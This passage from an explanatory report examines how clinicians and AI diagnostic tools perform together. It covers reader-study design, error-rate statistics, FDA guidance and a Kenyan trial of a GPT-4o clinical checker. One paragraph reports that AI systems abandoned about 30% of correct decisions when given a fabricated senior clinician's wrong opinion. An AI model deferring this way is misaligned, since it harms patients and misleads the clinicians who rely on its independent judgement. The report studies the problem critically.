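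If all three checkers share the error, however, no warning appears, and the light may even be green. One of the checkers, GPT-5.1, also gave the advice. This probably mattered little in the trial, because researchers had written the errors and GPT-5.1 was not especially likely to rate them highly. In a clinic, the errors would be GPT-5.1's own, and it might well rate them highly. The other two models may have learned the same errors from similar texts. The trial is therefore better evidence about how physicians respond to a good warning than about how often the warning would appear when they need it.

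Shared errors also do more harm if the doctor checks less carefully whenever the light isn't red. Suppose an AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations, and a doctor without the light misses 40% of them, or 20. With the light, she misses 20% of the errors it marks red and 80% of the rest.

| Errors the checkers share | Missed among red | Missed among the rest | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 50 | 8 of 40 | 8 of 10 | 16 |
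| 20 of 50 | 6 of 30 | 16 of 20 | 22 |

In this example, the light does more harm than good once the checkers share more than a third of the tool's errors. A hospital could measure that fraction by running the checkers on the tool's known mistakes before showing the light to any doctor. Using checkers from other developers, and leaving out the model that gave the advice, should lower the fraction but won't bring it to zero.

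A doctor can read a coloured light quickly, but a red light saves no time because she still has to check the recommendation. Physicians in the trial had about 75 minutes for six cases. In a clinic with ten minutes per patient, a doctor might see a red light and not have time to check the recommendation.

### Who judges first

Hospitals can also change how clinicians rely on a tool by changing when its output appears. Clinicians who judge a case before seeing the output form an independent answer, but may then be reluctant to change it. Output shown from the start can direct their search or lead them to stop searching too early.

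Cabitza and colleagues compared these arrangements using the knee MRI, ECG, spinal X-ray and endoscopy data already discussed. Their "traditional" order covers both AI-first and simultaneous display, so the results don't separate the two. They also examined a "displaced" arrangement, in which no clinician sees the AI's output. One clinician gives a judgement, and software compares it with the AI's. If they agree, the decision is final. If not, a second clinician judges the case without seeing either answer, and that judgement becomes the final decision.

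| Task | Traditional | Clinician first | Displaced | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 84% | 77% | **87%** | 80% |
| ECG | **82%** | 66% | 63% | 70% |
| Spinal X-ray | not tested | 88% | **89%** | 78% |
| Endoscopy | not tested | 80% | **85%** | 82% |

The displaced arrangement did best in three of the four tasks, though its one-point lead on the X-rays was not significant. The researchers only simulated this arrangement, by drawing random pairs of clinicians from the recorded first judgements. The traditional order was not tested on X-rays or endoscopy, and it might have done best there too.

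The displaced results follow from simple arithmetic if there are two possible answers and everyone's errors are unrelated. With clinicians right 76% of the time and an AI right 80% of the time, as in the MRI study, the final decision is right in three situations:

- The first clinician and the AI are both right: 0.76 × 0.80 = 60.8%
- Only the AI is right, and the second clinician agrees with it: 0.24 × 0.80 × 0.76 = 14.6%
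- Only the first clinician is right, and the second agrees with her: 0.76 × 0.20 × 0.76 = 11.6%

The total is 87.0%, which matches the simulated result. The ECG readers in this analysis were right only 54% of the time before seeing the AI, so a second reader could not reliably settle a disagreement. They needed the AI's help directly, which is probably why the traditional order worked best for them.

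The same formula shows that the displaced arrangement becomes less useful as AI improves. If the AI were right 95% of the time and the clinicians 76% of the time, the final accuracy would be 92%. The clinicians would have to be right at least 81% of the time for the arrangement to be more accurate than the AI alone. Part of the arrangement's advantage in the table also comes from its second clinician, whom the other arrangements lack. In a real hospital, a second clinician who is called only for disagreements would know that somebody had disputed the first opinion.

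For 100 MRI scans, the traditional order needs 100 human judgements and the clinician-first order needs 200. The displaced arrangement needs about 132, because the first clinician and the AI disagreed on 32% of scans. However, a second clinician has to start from the beginning, whereas a clinician who reconsiders her own answer already knows the case.

A randomised trial with a language model found a much smaller effect of order. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 US physicians up to six written cases, the same ones Goh and colleagues had used. The physicians worked with a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a diagnostic collaborator. Some consulted it from the start. Others first answered using ordinary references, then pasted in the case and their answers and received the model's opinion with a comparison of the two sets of answers.

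Physicians who saw the AI's advice before answering scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75%, then 82% after seeing the advice. The 3.0-percentage-point difference between the groups' final scores (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6) could easily be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which most directly affect treatment, the group that saw the advice first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points. In the other group, the advice improved the score for those decisions in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

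Here, the clinician-first order kept the physician's first judgement independent of the AI, but the model could read her answers. Those answers influenced the model's list, even though it was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering them. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the list contained all three of her diagnoses in 48% of cases when the model had seen them, compared with 3% when it had not.

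Lopez and colleagues saw the same drift. The clinician's seniority also mattered in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), where AI systems tended to resist advice from junior clinicians but more often followed advice from senior ones, even when it was wrong. A fabricated clinician's opinion favouring a wrong answer reversed about 30% of the systems' initially correct decisions. A better design would store the doctor's answer, send the model only the case, and then compare the two answers.

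Physicians may also take longer when they judge a case before using the AI. In the Everett trial, they averaged 631 seconds per case with the AI first and 688 seconds with it second, a difference that could be due to chance. Leaving out six physicians who hadn't followed the instructions widened the gap to 92 seconds, which would add about half an hour over 20 patients.

### An assistant that listens to the consultation

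In a live consultation, the doctor forms and revises her opinion as the patient talks, so judging and consulting the AI are not separate steps. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a commercial assistant that transcribes the conversation as it happens and displays a changing list of possible diagnoses, with questions to ask and examinations to consider.

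Thirteen family doctors in Madrid each held 20 spoken consultations on deliberately difficult cases, with patients played by a language model. At random, the doctors had either the assistant or no diagnostic aids, and they could submit up to three diagnoses.

Doctors included the correct diagnosis among their three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it, after statistical adjustment (a difference of 12.3 percentage points, 95% confidence interval 2.7 to 22.6). Their first choice was right in 57.0% of consultations with the assistant and 47.8% without it, but this difference was not significant. The doctors without the assistant couldn't look anything up, so it might help less in a real clinic, where they can. One of the study's three researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

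The assistant also ran unseen in the consultations where doctors worked without it, so the researchers could count how often doctors reached its wrong diagnosis by themselves. When the assistant's leading suggestion was wrong, doctors' first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of cases if they could see it and 38.8% if they couldn't. Most of the 55.8% may therefore be mistakes that doctors would have made anyway, rather than automation bias. The gap of 17 percentage points suggests that seeing the suggestion misled some doctors, but the confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 36.8, so it may have misled none.

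The assistant seemed to help most with the hardest cases and to lower accuracy in the easiest quarter by 7.7 points. A wrong suggestion might well distract a doctor from an obvious diagnosis, but the drop could also come from how the researchers defined easy cases, which were those that doctors without the assistant got right. Some of those doctors had probably been lucky, which would make doctors with the assistant look worse by comparison even if it did no harm.

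Consultations took an average of 35 seconds (10.7%) longer with the assistant. The extra time might be worthwhile if a suggested question reveals the diagnosis. But a wrong suggestion can influence the doctor's next question, and the assistant then uses the patient's answer, along with the rest of the conversation, to produce its next list. The designers could hide the diagnoses until the doctor has recorded one of her own. That would protect her first judgement, but the list would arrive too late to remind her to ask about a disease she hadn't considered.

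## Testing the clinician and the tool together before use

A hospital can't predict from experiments like these how an AI tool will perform with its own clinicians, because the result depends on who uses the tool, what the screen shows and when. Somebody has to test the tool with its intended users. This takes clinicians' time, so it helps to work out beforehand which failures to look for.

### Listing what could go wrong

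Engineers examine the clinician and the tool together through a hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways a system could cause harm. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* applies one such method, system-theoretic process analysis, to a program that helps clinicians diagnose disease from images. Analysts using this method look for unsafe interactions between the parts of a system, so they can find dangers even when no part has failed. For example, the program might give a technically correct explanation that the clinician misreads because she has a different idea of how the program works.

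The analysts first name the losses they want to prevent, such as harm to the patient or delayed treatment, and the hazards that could lead to them. They list five hazards here: the clinician may rely on the program too heavily, the clinician may avoid it, its explanations may be unclear or inconsistent, communication between the two may break down, and the clinician's understanding may not match the output. Next, they map who does what. The program gives a diagnosis and explains it, while the clinician asks for clarification, verifies the diagnosis and makes the final decision.

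They then take each of these actions and ask what would happen if it were missing, wrong, badly timed, or too short or too long. A radiologist who should verify a diagnosis might skip the check, look at the wrong patient's image, check only after signing the report, or stop as soon as she finds one abnormality. For the imaging program, they identified 12 unsafe actions in this step. In the last step, they traced the causes of each one and identified 22 scenarios.

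The paper uses these results to design a safer screen, but they can also serve as a plan for testing. Five of the unsafe actions might lead to tests like these:

| Unsafe action | Test | What to count |
|---|---|---|
| The program gives a wrong diagnosis | Include cases it got wrong in earlier runs | Missed-error rate |
| Its explanation is misleading | Show one diagnosis with a sound explanation to some clinicians and with a flawed one to others | Difference in correct final decisions |
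| Its output arrives late | Hold the output back until the clinician has begun her report | Corrections she still makes |
| The clinician accepts the output without checking | Put the evidence against a wrong output one click away | How often she opens it |
| The clinician disregards the program | Include cases that clinicians often miss and the program gets right | Share of correct advice she adopts |

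The paper's own prototype shows why the safeguards need testing too. Its screen warns the clinician when two methods of explaining the program's diagnosis highlight different parts of the image. The researchers measured agreement as the area both methods highlight divided by the area either highlights, and treated 0.4 or less as low. On 40 test images of moles and melanomas, the average was only 0.13 and the spread was small, so the warning would appear on nearly every image. In the paper's worked example, the screen prompts the clinician to look again at an unusual mole because agreement is 0.363, almost three times the average. No clinician had yet used the prototype, but dermatologists who did would presumably soon learn to ignore the warning.

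### When the prediction misleads

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes a test of a dyad that deliberately included bad AI performance. In 1985, Woods had already argued for measuring joint performance. In the 2025 test, 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed 10 historical intensive care cases as if monitoring the patients remotely.

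For every case, participants saw the patient's details, vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers compared four conditions: no AI help, a predicted percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care, annotations marking the relevant data, and both together. Participants rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. A good rating was high for patients heading for an emergency and low for those who weren't.

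Participants performed 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect, and adding them to the predictions made no significant difference.

These percentages are changes in performance relative to working without AI, at the two extremes of AI performance. They aren't error rates, so "120% worse" doesn't refer to a share of patients. A fall can exceed 100% if, for example, performance is the gap between nurses' average concern for emergencies and their average concern for stable patients. (The study's formula may be different.) If those averages were 7 and 3 without AI, a 60% gain would widen the gap from 4 points to 6.4. A 100% fall would close it, and a 120% fall would leave the nurses 0.8 points more worried about the stable patients than about the emergencies.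 Morey and colleagues report that participants with misleading predictions consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa.

The nurses made mistakes on some cases they handled easily by themselves when they saw a misleading AI prediction. Testing the nurses and the AI separately would have missed this problem. Because the nurses did well on some cases the algorithm struggled with, separate tests would have suggested that they were a good match and that the nurses could correct its errors. Follow-up analyses suggest that the nurses couldn't reliably tell when the AI was right, and that laziness or deliberate deference didn't cause their mistakes.

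The annotations marked data that did not always support the prediction, so they might have exposed a bad one. But the prediction appeared as a solid red bar, and Mike Rayo told Ohio State University that this bar overwhelmed everything else. Testing a version with a plainer bar would show how much of the effect came from the prediction and how much from its display.

Based on this work, the group proposes two minimum requirements for testing AI in safety-critical jobs. Evaluators should measure people and AI together. They should also test them on a range of challenging cases that includes strong, mediocre and poor AI performance, and report the results for each level separately.

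The second requirement matters because a good average can conceal severe failures for a few patients. Suppose a tool improves nurses' performance by 60% for 95 patients in 100 and worsens it by 110% for the other five. The average is still a gain of 51.5%. With effects of that size, the tool would have to worsen performance for more than a third of patients before the average showed a loss. A hospital might reasonably accept such a tool because it helps the 95, but it would want to know who the five were and whether another safeguard could protect them.

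The size of the effect among experienced staff is less clear, because the study included only twelve licensed nurses and because rating concern is a smaller commitment than calling an emergency team or sending it away. The study also had many participants but only ten patient cases, so the results at each extreme may depend on the peculiarities of a few cases.

Morey and colleagues concede that this kind of testing is slower and more expensive than running an algorithm on stored data, and they are writing software to make it cheaper. They warn against simply patching the faults a test reveals, because every test misses some faults and a patch can introduce new ones. They would rather use the results to help clinicians recognise and recover from failures that nobody foresaw.

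### Setting up a reader study

Researchers in medical imaging usually test a dyad with a reader study, in which clinicians judge a fixed set of cases with and without the tool. *Automated assessment of right ventricular systolic function from coronary angiograms* includes a small reader study of an AI that uses X-ray videos of the heart's arteries to estimate whether the right side of the heart is pumping poorly. Three heart specialists and a medical student judged 200 patients' videos, once without the AI and once with its risk score and verdict on the screen.

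A hospital could test the chest X-ray tool from the earlier example in seven steps:

1. Recruit the people who will use the tool. If trainees read X-rays at night, the study needs trainees as well as consultants, and enough of each to compare them.
2. Collect cases with known answers, and provide what readers would have at work. *Clinical Artificial Intelligence in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer* criticises small reader studies that leave out earlier images and clinical information.
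3. Choose the comparison. Each reader judges the cases with and without the tool, and the researchers also run the tool alone on the same cases. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that the question for clinical practice is whether physicians with AI do better than physicians without it. That is true of the decision to buy, but the hospital also needs the tool-alone result to learn whether the radiologist's review removes more errors than it adds.
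4. Set the order. Half the readers start with the tool and half without it, so that practice or boredom doesn't favour one arm. The tool's output should appear at the moment it would appear at work. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, the meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other, so a study with the wrong order could misjudge the tool.
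5. Leave a gap, called a washout, before anyone sees the same case again. The heart study left at least a week, and the breast screening study left six. A longer gap gives memory more time to fade, though readers' habits may also change in the meantime. If each reader instead sees half the cases with the tool and the other half without it, nobody sees a case twice, but the study needs more readers to even out the difficulty of the two halves.
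6. Plant AI errors, preferably real ones from earlier runs. Errors that researchers invent may be easier or harder to notice than the tool's own. Readers should know that the tool can be wrong, as its users would, but not where or how often.
7. Fix the outcomes in advance. They should include the final decision, the missed-error rate, the share of correct outputs that readers overturn, and the time per case. Readers shouldn't know the correct answers, and the tool's developers shouldn't see the test cases.

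A study of the dyad should count the cases that the tool rejects, because a clinician still has to decide about those patients. Leaving them out can also be misleading. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) gives the example of two phone apps that detect a skin disease with the same model. The app that discards more photographs as too poor to analyse will look more accurate, even though some of those photographs may have been good pictures of difficult cases.

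### How many AI errors the test needs

Suppose the hospital picks 200 X-rays at random and the tool is wrong on 5% of them, so the study contains about 10 AI errors. If the radiologists miss 3 of the 10, the missed-error rate is 30%, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%. With so few errors, the study can't show whether radiologists catch almost all of the tool's errors or miss most of them. Even if they missed none of the 10, the true rate could be as high as 31%.

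With 30 misses in 100 AI errors, the interval narrows to about 21% to 40%. But finding 100 errors by random selection would take about 2,000 X-rays. More accurate tools need larger tests. If a tool is wrong only 1% of the time, finding 100 errors would take about 10,000 X-rays.

Researchers can avoid this by enriching the sample, which means deliberately including more of the rare cases. The hospital could run the tool on its archive, pick 100 X-rays that the tool got wrong and 100 that it got right, and show the radiologists only those. The simple error rates from such a study are misleading, though, as these invented results show:

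| | Wrong on the 100 AI errors | Wrong on the 100 correct outputs | Error rate in the sample | Error rate at 5% AI errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists alone | 40 | 10 | 25% | 11.5% |
| AI alone | 100 | 0 | 50% | 5.0% |
| Dyad | 30 | 4 | 17% | 5.3% |

The dyad looks far better than the AI alone in the sample because AI errors make up half the cases, compared with 5% of the hospital's real patients. The researchers therefore have to weight each group by its share in practice, which gives the dyad an error rate of 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 4% = 5.3%. That is still much better than the radiologists alone, but no better than the AI alone, which has an error rate of 5%.

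After weighting, most of the dyad's error rate comes from correct outputs that the radiologists overturned. They overturned 4% of correct outputs, which contributes 3.8 of the 5.3 percentage points. That 4% is based on only four decisions, and its confidence interval is about 1% to 10%. Even if the missed-error rate were exactly 30%, the dyad's error rate in practice could be anywhere from about 2.5% to 11%. A study that enriches heavily for AI errors therefore still needs a large number of correct outputs.

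Reweighting corrects the mix of cases, but not the extra care that radiologists probably take with a tool that is wrong on half the X-rays. One remedy is to spread the errors across more radiologists. Ten radiologists could each read a different set of 200 X-rays, 10 of them with AI errors. The test would then cover 100 different errors, but each radiologist would work with a tool that was wrong only 5% of the time.

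But those 100 readings would carry less information than one reading from each of 100 people. A radiologist who trusts the tool too much will miss several of the ten errors she is shown, so her later readings add less information than her first. If each person contributes *m* readings, and *ρ* measures how alike one person's readings are on a scale from 0 to 1, the variance of the estimate is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. With ten readings each and a *ρ* of 0.2, the factor is 2.8. The 100 readings then carry about as much information as 36 independent ones, and the interval for a 30% missed-error rate widens from 21–40% to roughly 16–47%.

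The uncertainty grows further if all ten radiologists read the same ten errors, because one very obvious error would produce ten correct answers. The spinal X-ray result discussed earlier has this weakness, since all 16 orthopaedists saw the same four AI errors.

FDA makes the same point about repeated observations of one patient, and warns that ignoring how these observations are related can make confidence intervals too narrow. One method it recommends is the bootstrap. To apply it to readers, a statistician would draw readers at random from the study, each with all of their readings, and allow the same reader to come up more than once. The statistician would then calculate the result and repeat the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results gives the interval. The bootstrap can't make up for having very few readers, because three heart specialists can't represent heart specialists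 in general, however many videos they watch.

### Whether the test resembles the job

A study with plenty of readers and cases can still measure the wrong thing. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that this is common. They call the usual measures a "trap", an acronym for trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's task. All four treat the clinician as someone who accepts or rejects an output to answer the same question as the AI.

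In real work, a doctor may follow one part of a recommendation and ignore the rest, which is neither accepting nor rejecting it. The tool's role may also change once a hospital installs it. A clinician might consider a recommendation carefully in an experiment that shows it before she decides, but it would be useless if the hospital's software showed it only after she had entered the order. Similarly, a program that works well as a reference manual may work badly as an alarm. Sivaraman and colleagues therefore warn against applying results from one role to another.

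They also object to studies that report how often wrong AI advice "misled" clinicians. If an AI wrongly suggests pneumonia and a doctor half believes it, she might order a test or an early follow-up appointment, and the test might find what is really wrong. In an experiment that records only her diagnosis, this would be counted as harm. Some benefits also don't come from decisions, such as when a doctor uses the AI's explanation to help a patient understand the problem.

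These are good reasons to make the tests more realistic, and Sivaraman and colleagues say they don't want researchers to abandon reliance measures altogether. They suggest, for instance, that radiologists in a study should write their diagnosis as free text, as they would for a real patient, and that studies should measure the clinician's end goal. Wu and colleagues' experiment partly did this by scoring each doctor's whole written plan, so a doctor who rejected the AI's diagnosis but included the blood test it suggested got credit for the test.

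Reliance measures can also show why a new tool leaves patients no better off, which end results can't. The hospital needs to know whether clinicians ignored correct advice or followed wrong advice, because the remedies are different. A simple right-or-wrong score for reliance works better when the tool's task closely matches the clinician's decision. If a radiologist dismisses a box that correctly marks an abnormality and sends the patient home, the score describes that decision quite well. It would miss most of what happens when a clinician uses a chatbot that proposes a dozen actions.

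Tests also tend to stop too early. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replayed hospital admissions and other cases to AI systems, showing only the evidence available at each stage. They then rated the potential harm of every test, treatment and discharge decision. In 96 heart admissions at a Chinese teaching hospital, 55.2% of the runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis included at least one decision with moderate or severe potential harm. Many of these decisions omitted urgent steps. For instance, a system could omit a clot-preventing drug on the first day and still name the right disease at discharge.

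The systems made those decisions alone, but the second part of the audit is relevant to the dyad because it tested how they responded to feedback. At 150 points where a system had made its first error, the researchers gave the system either a bare rejection or a full correction that stated the problem, the right action and the reason. The bare rejection resolved 24.8% of the errors, and the full correction resolved 73.6%. However, a new potentially unsafe decision followed within the next two stages in 30.2% of runs after a full correction, compared with 19.7% after a bare rejection.

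The full correction still worked much better, leading to a clinically defensible recovery in 56.0% of cases instead of 15.0%. But a study that ended when the clinician corrected the AI would record a success and miss the new error. Tests of tools that work with a patient over several days should continue for at least a few decisions after each correction.

### What regulators ask for

FDA's 2025 draft guidance, which includes a section on the "human-device team", recommends that companies seeking to sell an AI device in the United States consider how users interact with it when they choose how to test it. If the device works largely by itself, standalone performance may matter most. If it assists a clinician, the evidence may have to show whether the clinician does at least as well with the device as without it or with another device. FDA notes that reader studies are typically the main evidence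 for imaging tools that aid clinical decisions.

The draft also covers usability, meaning whether users can correctly receive, understand, interpret and apply the device's information. For complex devices, it suggests a small clinical study that records how users interpreted the outputs and what they did next. Such a study would show much more about a dyad than a questionnaire on whether users liked the interface.

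A company could meet these recommendations and still not satisfy Morey and colleagues. It would also have to report results separately for right and wrong outputs, because a dyad could do better than the clinician alone on average but much worse whenever the tool was wrong.

The document doesn't bind anyone, and it still appears to be a draft in December 2026. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on its B-list, along with guidance on the human factors information that companies submit. FDA publishes B-list documents only as resources permit.

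Devices already on the market have less evidence behind them than the draft recommends. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* examined 903 devices and found that 505 (55.9%) reported a clinical performance study. For 218 (24.1%), the submission stated that no such study had been done, and the rest didn't specify. Of the 505 studies, 41 were identifiably prospective and 12 randomised, but about half didn't report a design. Some of these studies may have measured only the tool, so the share of devices with evidence on the dyad is probably lower than 55.9%.

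*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* attributes the shortage of evidence partly to the 510(k) pathway, through which most of these devices reach the market. A company using this pathway has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to an existing one. If the older product never had a rigorous clinical test, the newer one can reach the market without one too. A new X-ray tool could mark the same areas as its predecessor even if no one has measured how either tool affects radiologists' reports.

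Some decision-support software doesn't need FDA authorisation. In January 2026, the agency replaced its 2022 guidance on such software. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), it will now use "enforcement discretion" for some programs that give a single recommendation, meaning it won't enforce the device rules against them. This applies where only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions for software that isn't a device. A hospital that buys such a program may have to test it together with clinicians itself. The joint test still matters for these programs because a busy doctor might accept a single recommendation without looking further.

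For generative AI, the FDA has so far published only a discussion paper, released in August 2026. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to test a representative sample. The agency instead proposes a two-part evaluation, loosely modelled on how clinicians train and qualify. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), companies would first benchmark the device's knowledge, analysis, safety behaviour and communication, then confirm that it works under real or clinically representative conditions, though not always with a prospective study.

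The benchmarks would mostly measure how the tool performs alone, so evidence about how clinicians and the tool perform together would have to come from the second part. The value of that evidence depends heavily on whether "clinically representative" includes clinicians working under time pressure. The paper also treats tools for patients as potentially riskier than tools for professionals, because patients may be unable to recognise a wrong output, though professionals often miss wrong outputs too.

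Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the discussion paper consists largely of 26 questions and is neither draft nor final guidance. RAPS's *GenAI* reported that the agency had received more than 500 comments by November, with widely varying advice.

DECIDE-AI is a guideline for reporting the first, small-scale use of a decision-support system with real patients, the step between laboratory tests and large trials. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* says that 151 experts and 20 stakeholder groups took part in agreeing the guideline, which concentrates on clinical usefulness, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* reproduces its checklist of 17 AI-specific items and 10 general ones. Researchers should describe the intended users, how the system will fit into the care of patients, and how it might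 affect them. The suggested contents of the study's summary include the numbers of users and patients, the main safety outcomes and the human factors evaluated.

*Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* describes two companion guidelines to DECIDE-AI for larger trials. SPIRIT-AI covers trial plans, including how people will handle the system's inputs and outputs. CONSORT-AI covers published results, including how clinicians and the AI interacted, what skills users needed and what happened in cases with errors.

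All three are standards for reporting, so a study can follow them fully and still find that the dyad performs badly. They help a hospital see what a study left out. If a report on a sepsis alert gives the algorithm's accuracy but not how many nurses used it or what they did when it was wrong, the hospital knows it still has to test both.

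## Trials in routine care

In a trial in routine care, researchers follow real patients, so they can count the people who got worse as well as the decisions that were wrong. A reader study uses stored cases, so it can measure only the decisions. Clinicians in a trial also work under their usual pressure. Vyonne Njeri, who treats patients at a clinic in Nairobi, says in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that her team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to ask. At that pace she might skip a warning that she would have read in an experiment, though she might also take the warning more seriously with a sick baby in front of her.

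### Randomising clinicians instead of patients

In a drug trial, researchers usually assign each patient at random to one treatment or the other. This works less well for a tool that clinicians learn from. Suppose a tool warns a clinician on Monday that she forgot to record a child's temperature. On Tuesday, because of that warning, she records the temperature of a child in the group without the tool. The tool has improved care in both groups, so the trial will underestimate its effect.

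Researchers can reduce this problem by randomising clinicians, so that each always works with the tool or always without it. Such a cluster-randomised trial needs more patients, for the same reason that a reader study needs more readings when each reader contributes several. The Kenyan trial described next planned for 1.5 times as many patients as it would have needed if it had randomised them individually.

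### AI Consult in Kenya

AI Consult is the background checker with green, yellow and red lights mentioned earlier. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, built it into its electronic record. Whenever the clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the record so far to a language model. Green appears only as a tick. The clinician can choose whether to open a yellow warning, but a red one pops up and stays until she acknowledges it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians used an earlier version, which gave feedback only when they clicked a button, in only about 60% of visits.

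*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of AI Consult, running on GPT-4o, at 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers, who complete a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. Fifty-two worked with AI Consult, and 51 used the same record system without it.

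The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. Research assistants phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit, and family physicians then decided whether the treatment had failed. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in. Failure meant coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death.

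Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The trial therefore did not show a benefit, though its result is compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase.

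It may seem strange that the group with more failures had lower adjusted odds. This can happen when the two groups are spread unevenly over clinics with different failure rates, as in this invented example:

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 15 of 1,500 (1.0%) |
| Clinic B | 32 of 1,000 (3.2%) | 20 of 500 (4.0%) |
| Both clinics | 40 of 2,000 (2.0%) | 35 of 2,000 (1.8%) |

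The tool lowers the failure rate at each clinic, but the combined rate is higher with it because more of the patients treated with it attend Clinic B. Something similar probably happened in Kenya. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with AI Consult and 401 saw one without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. Adjusting for the clinic is therefore reasonable, but the direction of the result depends on the adjustment. NPR reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures without mentioning this.

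The results for the clinicians' notes were clearer. Physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and with AI Consult the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. This is good evidence that the tool improved the notes but weaker evidence that it improved care, because AI Consult checks the notes for gaps and lets clinicians copy its suggestions into them. For example, a clinician who has always told parents when to bring a baby back might now also write that advice down.

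Measures that depend less on the wording of the notes hardly changed. Agweyu and colleagues found no significant difference in correct antibiotic use, wrong malaria prescriptions or new diagnoses of high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the language model cost.

### Fewer errors without fewer failures

Process measures describe the care that clinicians give, while outcome measures describe what happens to patients. The earlier study by Korom and colleagues, several of whom work for OpenAI, found a benefit on process measures. It covered 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics and compared clinicians who had AI Consult with clinicians who did not. Independent physicians who rated visits from the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool.

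The study also reports that preventing one diagnostic error took 18.1 visits with the tool, and preventing one treatment error took 13.9. Together with the percentages, these figures imply that about 35% of visits without the tool contained a diagnostic error and about 55% a treatment error. Yet in follow-up calls, only 4.3% of patients whose clinician lacked the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 3.8% of patients whose clinician had it, and the difference was not significant. Most of the errors evidently had little effect on how patients felt soon afterwards. Some were omissions, such as leaving out patient education or a follow-up plan.

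A rough calculation shows that the two studies' results are compatible. Preventing one diagnostic error in every 18.1 visits means about 55 fewer errors per 1,000 patients. If one in 20 of those errors would have made treatment fail within two weeks, the tool would prevent about three failures per 1,000. That is within the trial's estimated range, which ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 to one more.

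The trial could not have detected such a small benefit, because Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 20 per 1,000 to 10. Under the same assumptions, detecting a fall from 20 to 17 would take more than 100,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

Many of the patients would also have recovered whatever the clinician did. About 60% had a feverish or infectious illness, and a child with a cold usually gets better with or without the right medicine. Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that even meaningful improvements in reasoning may change outcomes only slightly when so many conditions clear up by themselves.

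Two weeks is also too short for some benefits to appear. Njeri once saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose, and thought he had a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. If she had missed it, the cold would probably have cleared up within two weeks, and a follow-up call might well have recorded a success.

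Clinicians often did not follow the advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases, and at least 674 of these involved advice that it had not rated unsafe or inappropriate. Under-reliance was therefore probably much more common than automation bias in these cases, though some clinicians may have had good reasons that they didn't record.

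The comparison group may also have benefited from AI. Penda introduced the first version of the tool in February 2024, so some clinicians in that group had probably used it, and clinicians seem to learn from the alerts. During the earlier study, the share of visits that started with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool.

These are good reasons to expect a small effect, but they aren't evidence of one. A tool that improved notes without helping patients could have produced the same results.

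### Who read which mammogram

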